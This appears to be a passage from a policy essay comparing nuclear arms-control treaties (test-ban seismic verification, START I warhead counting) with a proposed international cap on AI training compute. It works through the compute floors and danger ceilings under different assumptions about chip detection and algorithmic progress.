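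The main difficulty was measuring yields. Each country estimated the other's from seismic waves, whose strength depends partly on the rock they travel through. Waves travelled more efficiently from the main Soviet test site than from Nevada, so the same reading meant a smaller explosion at the Soviet site. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the administration had misread the signals. The two governments had expected some error and had agreed not to treat one or two slight, accidental breaches a year as violations.

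In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. In 1990 they agreed on much stronger rules for on-site measurement, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

Outside estimates of training compute have a similar weakness, but inspectors with access to a developer's chips and records could do much better, as scientists did with instruments near the explosion. An AI treaty would need that access from the start. The nuclear powers could wait years for it because neither could build something irreversible during the dispute, but supporters of a compute cap fear that this could happen with AI.

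### Warheads in 1991

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is a better example of a limit below existing levels. It allowed each side 6,000 deployed strategic warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each had declared a little over 10,000 warheads, so each had to remove more than 4,000 from deployment in the seven years from 1994.

Even this total depended on a counting rule. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, so each country could deploy more than 6,000 weapons. The rule worked because both governments accepted it and inspectors could check it by counting aircraft. The treaty had rules for destroying launchers but did not require either side to dismantle the warheads it removed.

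START I limited how many weapons each side had, while a training cap limits how powerful each model may be. The MIRI draft doesn't limit how many models just below 10^24 FLOP a country may train with approval. START I shows that rivals can agree to go below what they already have and verify it, but it is little help in deciding where to cap a single model.

### Applying the floor and ceiling to AI

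Ships and warheads stayed expensive. A few years after 1922, a small navy still could not buy a 35,000-ton battleship cheaply, and no discovery let it get the same firepower from a tenth of the steel. Computers became cheaper every year, and AI models are becoming cheaper too, so Goodman and colleagues' framework is a more useful guide to training compute than the three arms treaties.

The floor for a training cap is the largest run someone could finish without inspectors noticing, and the ceiling is the compute at which danger begins. If inspectors cannot find a cluster of 1,000 H100s, its owner could reach about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume. If they can find any cluster larger than 16 H100s, the floor falls to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

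A treaty can therefore enforce a lower compute limit if it tracks chips. American export officials could do little to lower the limit they could enforce, because dozens of companies sold millions of personal computers to anyone who wanted one. AI chips come from far fewer suppliers. American companies could also make a strong case against export limits by arguing that foreign rivals would take their sales. That argument would be much weaker if the rivals had to obey the same cap.

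The MIRI draft also avoids the mistake of judging each machine alone. It treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, work together or are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second. This would cover the kind of clusters that made the MTOPS limit ineffective, though inspectors would still have to find them.

A falling ceiling is a bigger worry for AI than it was for military computing. Goodman and colleagues expected military requirements to fall slowly while the floor rose three- to fourfold in about five years. For AI, better methods would lower the ceiling much faster. Suppose danger begins at 10^27 FLOP with current methods and the largest undetected cluster has 1,000 H100s. The gap between floor and ceiling would close in about three years if methods improved threefold a year, and in a year and a half if they improved tenfold a year. If the largest undetected cluster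 had only 16 chips, the gap would close in about seven years at the slower rate and a little over three at the faster one.
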